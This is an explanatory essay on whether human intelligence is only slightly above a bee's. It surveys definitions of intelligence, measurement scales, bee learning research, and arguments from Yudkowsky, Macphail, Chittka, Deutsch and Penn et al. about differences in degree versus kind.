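# Is human intelligence only a small step above a bee's? Comparing minds on a single scale

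## The question and the terms it needs

Comparing the intelligence of different species is an old problem in psychology and biology, and researchers now face it with machines too. Most people assume that humans are far more intelligent than bees or any other insect. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think this impression comes from a narrow view of what minds can be. They suggest that if possible minds range up to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, then bees and humans may sit close together near the bottom of the scale. Other writers answer that humans differ from insects in kind, or that such different minds cannot be ranked on a single scale.

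Part of the disagreement comes from running different claims together. Call the difference in intelligence between a bee and a human the *bee-human gap*, and the difference between a human and a superintelligence the *human-superintelligence gap*, both on whatever measure is under discussion. Someone who calls human intelligence a small step above a bee's could then mean any of these:

1. The bee-human gap is small in itself.
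2. The bee-human gap is small beside the human-superintelligence gap.
3. The bee-human gap is small beside the differences among humans, such as the difference between an average person and Einstein.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a scale on which mice and humans are close together compared with what lies above them, but much further apart than any two humans. With a mouse in place of the bee, this accepts claim 2 and rejects claim 3. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog essay whose author once found this scale convincing, explains that if it were right, a machine that took ten years to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level might pass from an average person to Einstein in a day. A forum essay, *why do people think humans are stupid*, rejects claim 2.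 Its author thinks there is a change of kind somewhere between honeybees and humans and expects no further change of that sort above humans.

The claim that the gap between bee and human intelligence is small in itself has no meaning until someone names a unit. A distance of "five" could be five millimetres or five light years. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and some candidate measures give absurd answers. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if survival or number of offspring were the mark of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. By that measure, bees could even rank above humans.

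Claims 2 and 3 do not depend on the choice of unit, since a road twice as long as another in kilometres is also twice as long in miles. But they do require that both gaps lie on the same scale and that differences on that scale mean something. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls the underlying assumption "commensurability": one dimension, or a small set of them, is enough to compare all forms of intelligence.

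### Bees as research animals

There are roughly 20,000 species of bee, and many of them live alone. Much of the research on bee intelligence uses two social kinds, the honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) and the bumblebees (the genus *Bombus*). An adult honeybee worker lives for weeks in summer, or for some months if it has to last the winter, and spends the first part of that time inside the hive. According to *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of the biologist Lars Chittka's book *The Mind of a Bee*, workers start to forage at about two to three weeks old. *Adaptations during Maturation in an Identified Honeybee Interneuron* counted returning workers older than ten days as foragers. A summer forager therefore has only weeks to learn about the world outside the hive and use what it learns.

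A foraging bee has to learn which flowers currently hold food, where they are and how to get home. Much of this is associative learning, which means linking one event or action with another, such as a colour with nectar. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a meeting on intelligence across species, describes honeybees that link particular flowers with rewards and steer by landmarks and the position of the sun. It also describes bumblebees that learn from other bees behaviours too difficult to invent alone. Just before a honeybee starts foraging, its mushroom bodies, the parts of the insect brain where much learning takes place, grow by 15 to 20 per cent.

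Bees are hard to test because nobody can tell a bee what the task is. The experimenter has to reward the right behaviour, usually with sugar, and cannot easily tell whether a bee that fails was unable to solve the problem or never worked out what the problem was. Motivation also affects scores. Bees easily tell squares from triangles when mistakes are penalised, but for decades scientists believed they could not, because the earlier experiments had no penalty and the bees chose quickly and carelessly. A low score from a bee is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a low score from a person who understands the instructions and is trying.

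A honeybee worker's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and contains about 810,000 neurons, or nerve cells, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. The usual round figure is a million. The usual figure for a human is 86 billion, but it is less certain than it may seem. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for a comparison with bees. Across those estimates, a human has about 75,000 to 120,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee worker. What this ratio implies about intelligence is a separate question, and neurons are only one of the things in a brain that can be counted.

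### Three definitions of intelligence

Scientists have not agreed on a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected about 70. Three ideas recur in those definitions and in later work, and they lead to quite different judgments about bees.

Legg and Hutter condensed the definitions they had collected into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as memory, planning and reasoning, and leave open which of these an agent needs. A bee that reaches its food by inherited routine therefore still achieves a goal. But its range is narrow, since it does well in a meadow and fails almost everywhere else that a human can cope. How badly it fails overall depends on which environments are included and how much weight each one gets.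 Legg and Hutter call this weighting problem fundamental, and it arises even in comparisons between people from different cultures.

**Flexible solving of new problems.** An older definition of intelligence, from the psychologist W. V. Bingham, is "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". Biologists often prefer a similar definition. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, which makes a case for the intelligence of a jumping spider, treats flexible problem-solving as the core of intelligence, on a continuum from skills tied to one domain to skills that work in many. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* reports the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth's definition of intelligence as behavioural flexibility and the capacity to innovate. Under these definitions, a bee shows intelligence by coping when its routine stops working, not by carrying out the routine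 efficiently.

The weak point is deciding which problems are hard enough to count. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) notes that certain slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, and that nobody would rank them above humans even if they did it faster. Restricting the test to "complex" problems does not help much, because there is no accepted standard of complexity and a problem that is complex for one kind of creature may be trivial for another. Chen also imagines a man inside an enormously strong and precise robot, who can solve many problems he could not solve without it, though his mind is the same. Similarly, an insect's failures may owe as much to its lack of hands as to its brain.

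Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it started with (its priors), how much experience it needed and how far the tasks departed from that experience. He argues against measuring skill alone because a designer can produce any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, and would probably learn other things well too. We can't infer the same about a chess program. By Chollet's measure, a bee that learned the colour of a rewarding flower in five visits would show more intelligence than one that needed fifty, even if both ended up equally good foragers. The measure would also give a bee less credit for whatever evolution had already built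 in.

Which of two minds counts as more intelligent can depend on the definition used. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can accomplish far more today, but the child may pick up new things faster. The size of the gap between bees and humans can also depend on the definition. A human's lead in goals achieved includes everything that schooling and tools have added, while a comparison of learning efficiency is meant to exclude much of that.

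### Four kinds of scale

Choosing a definition settles what to measure, but not which arithmetic operations are meaningful on the resulting numbers. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946. It sorts scales by the changes one can make to all the numbers without losing any information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this classification to AI.

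| Scale | What it gives | Everyday example | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Finishing places in a race | Any that keep the order |
| Interval | Order and comparable differences, with an arbitrary zero | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number |
| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Mass in kilograms | Multiply by a positive number |

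Finishing places in a race show who won but not by how much. With temperatures, we can also compare differences. The step from 15 to 25 °C is twice the step from 17 to 22 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Mass has a true zero, so a bag that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds.

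If we know only the order of a bee, a human and a superintelligence, we can label them 1, 2 and 3, or just as correctly 1, 50 and 51. The two gaps are equal under the first labelling, but under the second the gap between bee and human is 49 times the gap between human and superintelligence. This is why claims 2 and 3 need at least an interval scale. Perrier gives leaderboards of AI models as a typical ordinal case, since they show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

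On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Each whole step in earthquake magnitude, for example, means ten times as much ground movement. The choice between ordinary and logarithmic spacing greatly changes how far apart bees and humans appear. On a one-metre ruler with ordinary spacing, running from zero to a human's 86 billion neurons, the bee sits about a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. On a logarithmic ruler running from one neuron to 86 billion, it sits just past the middle. People could therefore agree on every fact about brains and still disagree about which picture is right.

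Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use a logarithmic scale for ability itself. In the base-ten version, a task that 10 to 100 per cent of the world's population can do has a level between 0 and 1, a task that 1 to 10 per cent can do has a level between 1 and 2, and so on by factors of ten. They see no objection in principle to building scales for cognition from familiar reference points, as people did for temperature with freezing and boiling water. Their own reference point is humanity, which limits the scale's use for bees, because any task that every human can do has a level of zero, however hard it would be for an insect.

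### Why a bee has no IQ

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the most familiar number for intelligence, and it too depends on a human reference group. It grew out of a test that the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed in 1905, a set of 30 short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. IQ was originally a child's mental age, estimated from the test, divided by the child's true age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. This ratio never made sense for adults. Modern testers instead fit the scores of a large group to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15. An IQ of 130 means a person did better than about 98 per cent of the group.

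An IQ is a person's position in a human population, like a finishing place in a race. It has no zero that stands for an absence of intelligence, and a ten-point difference does not necessarily represent the same difference in ability at different places on the scale. The same answers also give different IQs depending on whose results they are compared with. Raw performance on the tests rose so much over the 20th century that test makers had to keep resetting the average.

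A bee cannot take an IQ test, and scoring it as zero or some very low number would be a mistake, because IQ points are defined by the spread of scores in a group that does not include bees. Chen makes the same observation about cats, dogs, infants and people who cannot read, and adds that being unable to take the test does not show that someone is less intelligent than the people who can. The scale also fails at the top. If the bell curve held that far, about one person in 75 billion would have an IQ of 200. That is several times the number of people alive, so there is no population that could define an "IQ of 1,000" for a superintelligence.

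## Two arguments that humans are only slightly above bees

People can conclude that humans are only a little above bees either by asking how far other minds might exceed ours or by arguing that bees already have most of the mechanisms behind human thinking. The evidence for one argument has little bearing on the other.

### The room above humans

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky answers one scale of intelligence with another. The first runs from "village idiot" to Einstein and shows how the range of intelligence looks in everyday life, where we deal only with other people. His own scale places those two close together near the left end, along with a mouse and a chimp. Far to the right, he imagines minds such as a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

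The lowest animal in the drawing is a mouse, so the bee version extends the original argument. Whether the extension works depends on what the line measures. Yudkowsky gives the line no units, but he uses three standards of closeness in the essay, and the bee's place on the line depends on which one he applies.

His main reason for drawing the village idiot next to Einstein is that their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he thinks any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". In a discussion of the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter pointed out that a mouse has all of these parts too. By this standard, the mouse should be very close to Einstein on the scale. A bee should be far away, because its brain has none of these parts and is laid out differently, and its ancestors split from ours about half a billion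 years ago. A difference in design also doesn't show which of two animals is more intelligent, as with a bee and an octopus, whose brains differ greatly.

Yudkowsky also writes that a chimp could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. This is probably true, but it mostly reflects the limits of chimps. A bee presumably can't tell a chimp from a professor, and people might be unable to tell a superintelligence from another one a thousand times more capable. If observers can't see differences far above their own level, this test would make the gaps above humans look small too, not just the gaps among them. Yudkowsky adds that our descendants may not see much of a difference between Einstein and the village idiot either. That is less clear, since better judges sometimes see finer differences. A chess master, for example, can rank two beginners more reliably than the beginners can.

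The third standard is efficiency compared with a theoretical optimum. Yudkowsky rates Einstein, in absolute terms, as about as efficient as the US Department of Defense. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, and nobody comes close. People also have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even with trillions of synapses (connections between neurons) at work. His explanation is that evolution shaped our brains for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and Einstein had to do physics with a brain like that.

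This standard does support the bee version. Suppose we score minds from 0, for no use of the available evidence, to 100, for perfect use, and suppose humans score 1. A bee can't score below 0, so humans are at most 1 point above bees but 99 points below the top. This result doesn't depend on any facts about bees, and it would be much the same for a stone.

But the result depends on the human score of 1, which nobody has measured. Some of the 99 points above that score might also be out of reach for any physical machine. And the result holds only on a linear scale. If the bee scores 0.0001, then on a logarithmic scale the human is four factors of ten above the bee but only two below perfection.

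### Hofstadter's objection

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky showed his drawing to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to a "cultural gap". He had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain at the age of twelve, so he could not think of Einstein as the far end of any scale. He concedes that it is a fallacy to draw conclusions from science fiction. The drawing illustrates his view but gives no independent reason to believe it.

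Commenters on Overcoming Bias gave a better account of what the two men might disagree about. Anna Salamon suggested that one scale could measure how much design effort it takes to build a mind, and another how much that mind can accomplish. Humans are close together on the design scale, since the genetic differences between chimps and humans took much longer to evolve than those among humans. It is less obvious that they are close together on the accomplishment scale, especially if it is linear rather than logarithmic.

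Yudkowsky replied that accomplishment is too easy a measure to rig. If we count how many times someone has invented general relativity, we can put Einstein as far ahead as we like. He wanted to compare whatever produces the accomplishments instead. He imagined two identical Einsteins with the same education, one locked in an asylum and the other free to do physics. Their achievements would look very different even though they started with the same mind and many of the same ideas.

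This deals with the relativity scale, but it doesn't fully answer Hofstadter. Another commenter defended him by arguing that the range of problems Einstein could solve, and of ideas he could understand, seems many times larger than the village idiot's. That difference doesn't depend on one lucky achievement, and small changes in a brain might well have large effects on what it can do.

Hofstadter's view may not help someone who thinks that people in general are far above bees. One commenter pointed out that if theoretical physics is the measure, Einstein is far to the right and the average person is level with the chimp and the mouse, because none of them can do any. A bee would be there too. If language is the measure, the average person moves back next to Einstein and the chimp drops well behind. Hofstadter was objecting to how Yudkowsky had spaced the humans, and Einstein can be far from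 the village idiot even if the scale continues well beyond Einstein.

### Is the human brain near a limit?

A more careful argument that intelligence could exceed the human level is based on the brain's physical limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". By intelligence he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He accepts that it has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparisons. Houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

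Human thinking, even in groups and with technology, depends on an organ that has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second. A modern computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times the firing rate of a neuron, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and engineers can copy and edit its programs far more easily than they can a brain. Carlsmith also points out that ability varies among humans and across species, and that machines had matched or beaten people at tasks such as calculation, game-playing and image recognition.

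These figures make it hard to believe that the human brain is the best possible thinking device, but we can't tell from them how much more intelligence we would get by lifting the limits. A bee's brain run a million times faster might just reach the same decisions a million times sooner. Carlsmith does not estimate how far intelligence could exceed ours, and his argument does not involve bees.

Carlsmith is also wary of inferring a species' intelligence from its power. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, which counts against the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent. A single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. So cities and particle colliders are evidence of what human minds can do with an inherited culture, and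 it is not obvious how much of that is due to the individual brain.

The Overcoming Bias thread contains one more argument, based on timing, that there is room above human intelligence. If our ancestors' brains had been well past the minimum that technology requires, they would have developed it earlier. So we are probably only a little above that minimum, allowing for the knowledge that builds up over generations. This seems a decent reason to think humans are among the less intelligent of the possible species that could build a technological civilisation. It doesn't show that we are close to bees, because the minimum could itself be very far above a bee.

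### The machinery that bees share with other animals

The case from below goes back to Charles Darwin, who held that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recounts that evolutionary theory gave psychologists a reason to expect some continuity between animal minds and ours, and that they looked for it in studies of learning. More recently, *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) reviews work mainly with pigeons and concludes that the usual distinctions between human and animal cognition may be greatly exaggerated. But even if humans and other animals differ only in degree, the difference can be enormous.

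Much of the relevant evidence on bees comes from a long research programme at the University of Hawaii. Bitterman (1996), in *Comparative analysis of learning in honeybees*, describes how his group adapted experiments designed for rats, pigeons and goldfish to bees. In one, a forager shuttled between two laboratory windows, each with a target carrying one of two odours. One odour always came with a drop of sugar solution four times as large as the other's. The experimenters then replaced the sugar solution with water and counted how often she touched each target.

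Bees that had met both odours the same number of times preferred the one that had come with the large drop, but bees that had received eight large drops and sixteen small ones had no clear preference. A greater number of rewards could evidently make up for their smaller size. Bitterman's simplest explanation is that the link between an odour and food grows stronger with both the number and the size of the rewards, so a bee would not need to remember how big each drop was.

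Bees also resembled rats in more specific ways. They flew sooner to an odour that signalled a stronger sugar solution, much as rats run faster for one. In other tests, the experimenters held bees in harnesses and trained them to stick out their tongues at an odour. These tests produced many effects also seen in vertebrates, such as second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal because it predicts another signal it has already learned.

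Bitterman found a few differences between bees and vertebrates. In one experiment, bees got sugar only if they switched away from the colour they had just fed on. Over 24 visits they kept returning to the old colour and did not improve. Rats tend to avoid places they have just visited. Bitterman suggests that a reward briefly makes a place, and perhaps a colour, more attractive, and he mentions similar results in pigeons. He concludes that bees are "strikingly similar" to vertebrates in many respects, and that none of the differences he found clearly shows that they learn differently. The similarity surprised him because the last common ancestor of bees and vertebrates can hardly have had a brain.

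The similarity is impressive, but it is limited to learning from rewards and signals, and bees are mostly compared with rats, pigeons and fish. To extend the comparison to humans, we need a reason to think that the minds of these vertebrates are close to ours.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail seems at first to provide one. He proposed a null hypothesis, which is a default assumption of no difference that researchers keep until evidence overturns it. His was that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intellect, either in degree or in kind. Under this hypothesis, a goldfish and a chimpanzee are assumed to be equally intelligent until someone shows otherwise.

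Macphail reviewed the laboratory studies and found that reported differences between species tended not to hold up. Like bees, nonhuman vertebrates can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so he wanted experimenters to vary the conditions before drawing conclusions. Pigeons, for example, once did much worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal has to collect food from several arms without returning to those it has emptied. After other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, their pigeons did as well as the rats had. Macphail suspected that the core of animal intelligence is the ability to form associations. This ability lets animals identify what causes what, which is useful in every habitat.

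If we add Bitterman's bees to Macphail's vertebrates, bees, fish and apes all come out at about the same level. But Macphail left open whether any living animals are at a lower grade than the vertebrates, and he put humans in a grade of their own. In his view, we share the general intelligence of other vertebrates but also have an inborn capacity to acquire language, which raises our problem-solving "far above" theirs.

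So Macphail's hypothesis would remove the gap between bees and chimpanzees but leave a large one between chimpanzees and humans. That is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's drawing, in which the mouse, the chimp and the human stand at different points on a smooth line. Anyone who uses Macphail's work to argue that humans are close to bees has to drop his exception for language or argue that language adds less than he thought.

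H. B. Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, raised a more basic problem in a commentary printed with Macphail's article. Without an agreed definition of intelligence that yields a quantitative scale, he wrote, nobody can justifiably claim that quantitative differences do or don't exist. At most, Macphail could say that nobody had demonstrated any. Barlow suggested measuring one part of intelligence by counting how many examples an animal needs before it reliably detects an association, and comparing this with the smallest number that statistics allows.

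This resembles Yudkowsky's efficiency standard, but for a single task that bees can do. On that task, a bee might come close to a human. If both were near the statistical minimum, no mind could do much better than either of them. Barlow thought that versatility, the range of associations an animal can detect at all, mattered at least as much, and he found it absurd to suppose that all animals were equally versatile.

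Specialists still disagree about Macphail's hypothesis. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind but argue that they differ in degree. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses research on birds to argue that species do differ in intelligence and that some animal behaviour goes beyond association. A more sympathetic editorial, which borrows Macphail's title, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, concludes that 30 years of research have made his idea look less implausible than it did when he proposed it. This debate does not settle anything about insects, which the hypothesis never covered.

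### What small brains can do

In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven tried to answer the obvious objection to putting bees near humans, which is that bees' brains are so much smaller. They point out that insects have large repertoires of movement and complex societies despite their very small brains. They also cite computer models of neural circuits, which suggest that some insect abilities, including attention, a sense of number and something like sorting objects into categories, may need very few neurons.

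Chittka and Niven argue that large brains are partly a result of body size. Large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons, so their brains take up more space regardless of what they do. Large brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which make the senses more precise and perception more detailed, and allow more parallel processing and storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that these gains produce qualitative changes in behaviour, and suspect that how a brain divides up and connects its circuits matters more. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka says that large brains often contain "just an endless repetition of the same neural circuits", and compares them to bigger hard drives.

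Neuron counts have a similar weakness. Chittka and Rossi, in *Social cognition in insects*, argue that the number of neurons may predict cognition no better than overall brain size does, unless we also know how the neurons connect. If they are right, we can't conclude from the human lead in neurons, roughly 100,000 to one, either that we are 100,000 times as intelligent or that the lead makes little difference. Human brains could differ from bee brains in the very connections that Chittka and Niven consider important. Extra storage may also matter more than the hard-drive comparison suggests, because an animal that can hold only a few items in mind can't follow an argument with twenty steps, however good its circuits are.

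A recent version of the case relies less on size. Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, propose that researchers break complex abilities down into basic operations, or "cognitive primitives", that humans and insects share. They expect this to reveal cellular and molecular processes that evolution has conserved. This is a sensible research programme, but even if it succeeds, it won't show how close human and insect intelligence are, because the same basic operations can be combined into very different abilities.

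### Like behaviour from unlike mechanisms

All of this relies on inferring what goes on inside bees from what they do, which requires care because two animals can pass the same test in different ways. Bitterman himself saw that shared mechanisms are less plausible for bees and vertebrates than for fish and mammals, because bees evolved most of their learning machinery separately. His partial answer was that physics and the available materials may allow only a few ways to build a system that learns, just as there are only so many ways to build a bridge.

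Bees and humans seem to use different mechanisms to count. *Counting insects* reports that bees can handle sets of up to about four items, a limit similar to that of the human system for small numbers. But mammals take in a small group at a glance, while honeybees appear to inspect the items one at a time, even when they could see them all at once, according to *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*. Bees have also passed a test that seemed to require the concepts "above" and "below". Slow-motion film in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* showed that a bee can solve it by checking the lower of two shapes.

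The computer models of small circuits raise a similar worry. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* also reports that a model with a single artificial neuron matched the success rate of real honeybees on a number task. This supports Chittka and Niven's argument by showing how few neurons the task needs, but it also makes the task weaker evidence of intelligence. If one neuron is enough to pass, then passing doesn't show that bees are close to humans in intelligence.

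A hive's behaviour can also look clever but have simple causes. When the air in a hive gets stale, more and more bees start to fan their wings, and the number fanning keeps pace with the need. The naturalist François Huber explained this without appealing to planning or communication. In his theory, as *Your Book Review* describes it, each bee starts to fan when the smell passes her own threshold, which differs from bee to bee.

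But shortcuts shouldn't count against bees alone. The researchers who filmed the "above" and "below" test wondered whether pigeons, chimpanzees, or even people given no verbal instructions might use the same trick. How much a shortcut matters also depends on how we define intelligence. Any method that works is enough if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but the method matters a lot if intelligence is the ability to solve new problems flexibly. A bee that has learned to check the lower shape will fail once the experimenter changes the task so that checking it no longer helps.

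### Why the two arguments are independent

The efficiency calculation gave the same result for a stone as for a bee, so the case from above would hold even if bees were very simple. It can establish that the gap between bees and humans is small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

The case from below could also succeed even if nothing more intelligent than a human were possible. Suppose that bees have eight out of every ten basic operations that human brains use, and that the human brain is as intelligent as any physical system can be. It would then make some sense to say that bees are close to us. But the gap between humans and superintelligence would be zero, so the gap between bees and humans, however small, would be larger.

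Someone can accept both arguments, but there is some tension between them. Part of Carlsmith's case for room above humans is that machines can be much larger than brains and have much more memory. Part of Chittka and Niven's case is that size mostly adds storage and detail. If they are right, a computer the size of a warehouse might be little more than a human mind with extra storage. If size instead makes a great difference above the human level, it is hard to see why our larger brains should put us only slightly above bees. Someone who holds both views therefore needs another source of improvement, and the natural candidate is better wiring, since engineers could perhaps design circuits that evolution never tried. But then it matters how much of the difference between a bee and a human is also a difference in wiring.

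## The argument that humans differ from bees in kind

Bees and humans may share much of their machinery for learning and still differ in kind. Two minds differ in degree if more of the same ability would close the gap, as a slow runner could catch a fast one by speeding up. They differ in kind if one lacks an ability that extra speed or practice would not supply. People who think humans differ from bees in kind disagree about which ability bees lack. They also need a separate argument to claim that no greater mind could differ from ours in the same way.

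### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything any other mind could. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he starts with hardware. A computer is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the brain is a universal computer, limited only by its speed and memory. He says we can extend both, because if someone builds a machine that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

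The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special hardware the aliens had for this would still be a kind of computer, and we could add a device to our brains that sent the same signals. But the same argument would imply that bees could understand whatever we can, since one could in principle add devices to a bee as well. Deutsch himself thinks that a human mind could run on an ape's brain if someone rewired it in enough detail, so his threshold must lie in the software.

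The software Deutsch has in mind is the ability to create explanations. In another interview, Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he points out that no other species has ever made a campfire, though many would have benefited from one. Evolution works through small steps that each have to be useful, and half a campfire is useless. The bombardier beetle could evolve to squirt boiling water at its enemies because cold water already helped a little and warm water helped more. A person can imagine the finished fire and work towards it. Deutsch thinks no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than this, and that supposing otherwise amounts to believing in the supernatural.

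In the forum essay *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod uses a similar idea to argue that humans differ from honeybees in kind. He or she borrows a distinction from computer science. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't check whether a string contains as many As as Bs however long the string is. A Turing machine can, because its memory is unlimited. More powerful computers may be faster, but they can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. DragonGod thinks humans have made a comparable jump to being "universal learners". When an idea is too large to hold in mind at once, we can use pen and paper or a laptop.

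Universality in the computing sense doesn't separate us from bees, because very simple machines have it. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and a large enough grid can carry out any computation. DragonGod accepts that an ant's brain is probably universal too, but says that nobody can teach an ant how a universal computer works, whereas humans invented the idea. This is a real difference, but it shows that humans can learn one very general thing, not that they can learn everything that can be learned.

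Real minds also run out of time and memory. Strictly speaking, any machine with a finite memory is a finite-state machine, and that includes a human with a laptop. We can treat the laptop as universal because its memory far exceeds what most tasks need, but then the distinction depends on the amount of memory, which is a difference of degree. Pen and paper may not give a human a superintelligence's understanding either. Given enough centuries, a clerk could work through every step of a superintelligence's calculations by hand without understanding what they were about.

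Differences among humans make it harder to defend the idea of a sharp line. Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey and have trouble with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn it if they wanted to and first absorbed the culture it belongs to. Those conditions make his claim very hard to test. One commenter on the essay asked DragonGod to name the IQ at which a person becomes a universal learner. If there isn't one, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than we do.

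### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make a more specific proposal that researchers can test on animals. They argue that many animals can learn relations between things they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, pre-school children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest looks nothing like a doghouse, but it plays the same role for the bird as the doghouse does for the dog.

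In a common test, an animal sees a sample pair of objects and has to choose another pair that matches it. If the sample is two identical objects, AA, the right choice is BB, not CD. If the sample is two different objects, EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of this test. But an animal could pass by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the sample, without understanding "same" and "different".

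An experiment with two baboons and two people suggests that baboons rely on variety to tell "same" from "different". Both species learned the task with sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical icons. So a baboon that relies on variety should have trouble with the smaller "different" samples but not with the "same" ones. The baboons fell to chance on "different" trials and did as well as before on "same" trials. The change made almost no difference to the people.

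Baboons in another study had already learned to judge whether objects looked the same and to sort things into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to reliably treat two foods as "the same". The best evidence for true analogy in an animal came from a chimpanzee called Sarah, who seemed to know that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. As of 2008, nobody had repeated that result, and later tests with shapes showed that she was counting how many features had changed.

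Penn and colleagues say little about bees, except that honeybees use memories of several landmarks to find their way home. Their threshold separates humans from all other living animals, so bees fall on the same side as chimpanzees, much as they did under Macphail's exception for language. The threshold therefore can't explain the whole gap between bees and humans unless bees and chimpanzees are equally intelligent.

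In a footnote, they also accept that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree, and say that by "discontinuity" they mean a large gap in function between living species. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply printed with their article, argues that the gap looks like a break only because our closest relatives are extinct, and that it is premature to trace everything to one trait. The point about the break seems right, but the extinctions don't make a bee any closer to us. Wasserman's reply, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the right experiences first.

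If this is the right threshold, there is some reason to think it might be the last of its type. A mind that can compare relations can also compare the results of those comparisons, and so on until it runs out of memory. Penn and colleagues don't make this argument, and it doesn't rule out a new ability of a quite different type.

### When more of the same produces something new

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think that no special new mechanism is necessary to explain human intelligence. They argue that a general increase in information capacity made language, logic and complex tool use possible. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time.

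The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of how this could work. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items, so an animal that can remember only three will never recognise it. One more place in memory is a small difference of degree, but it makes a new ability possible.

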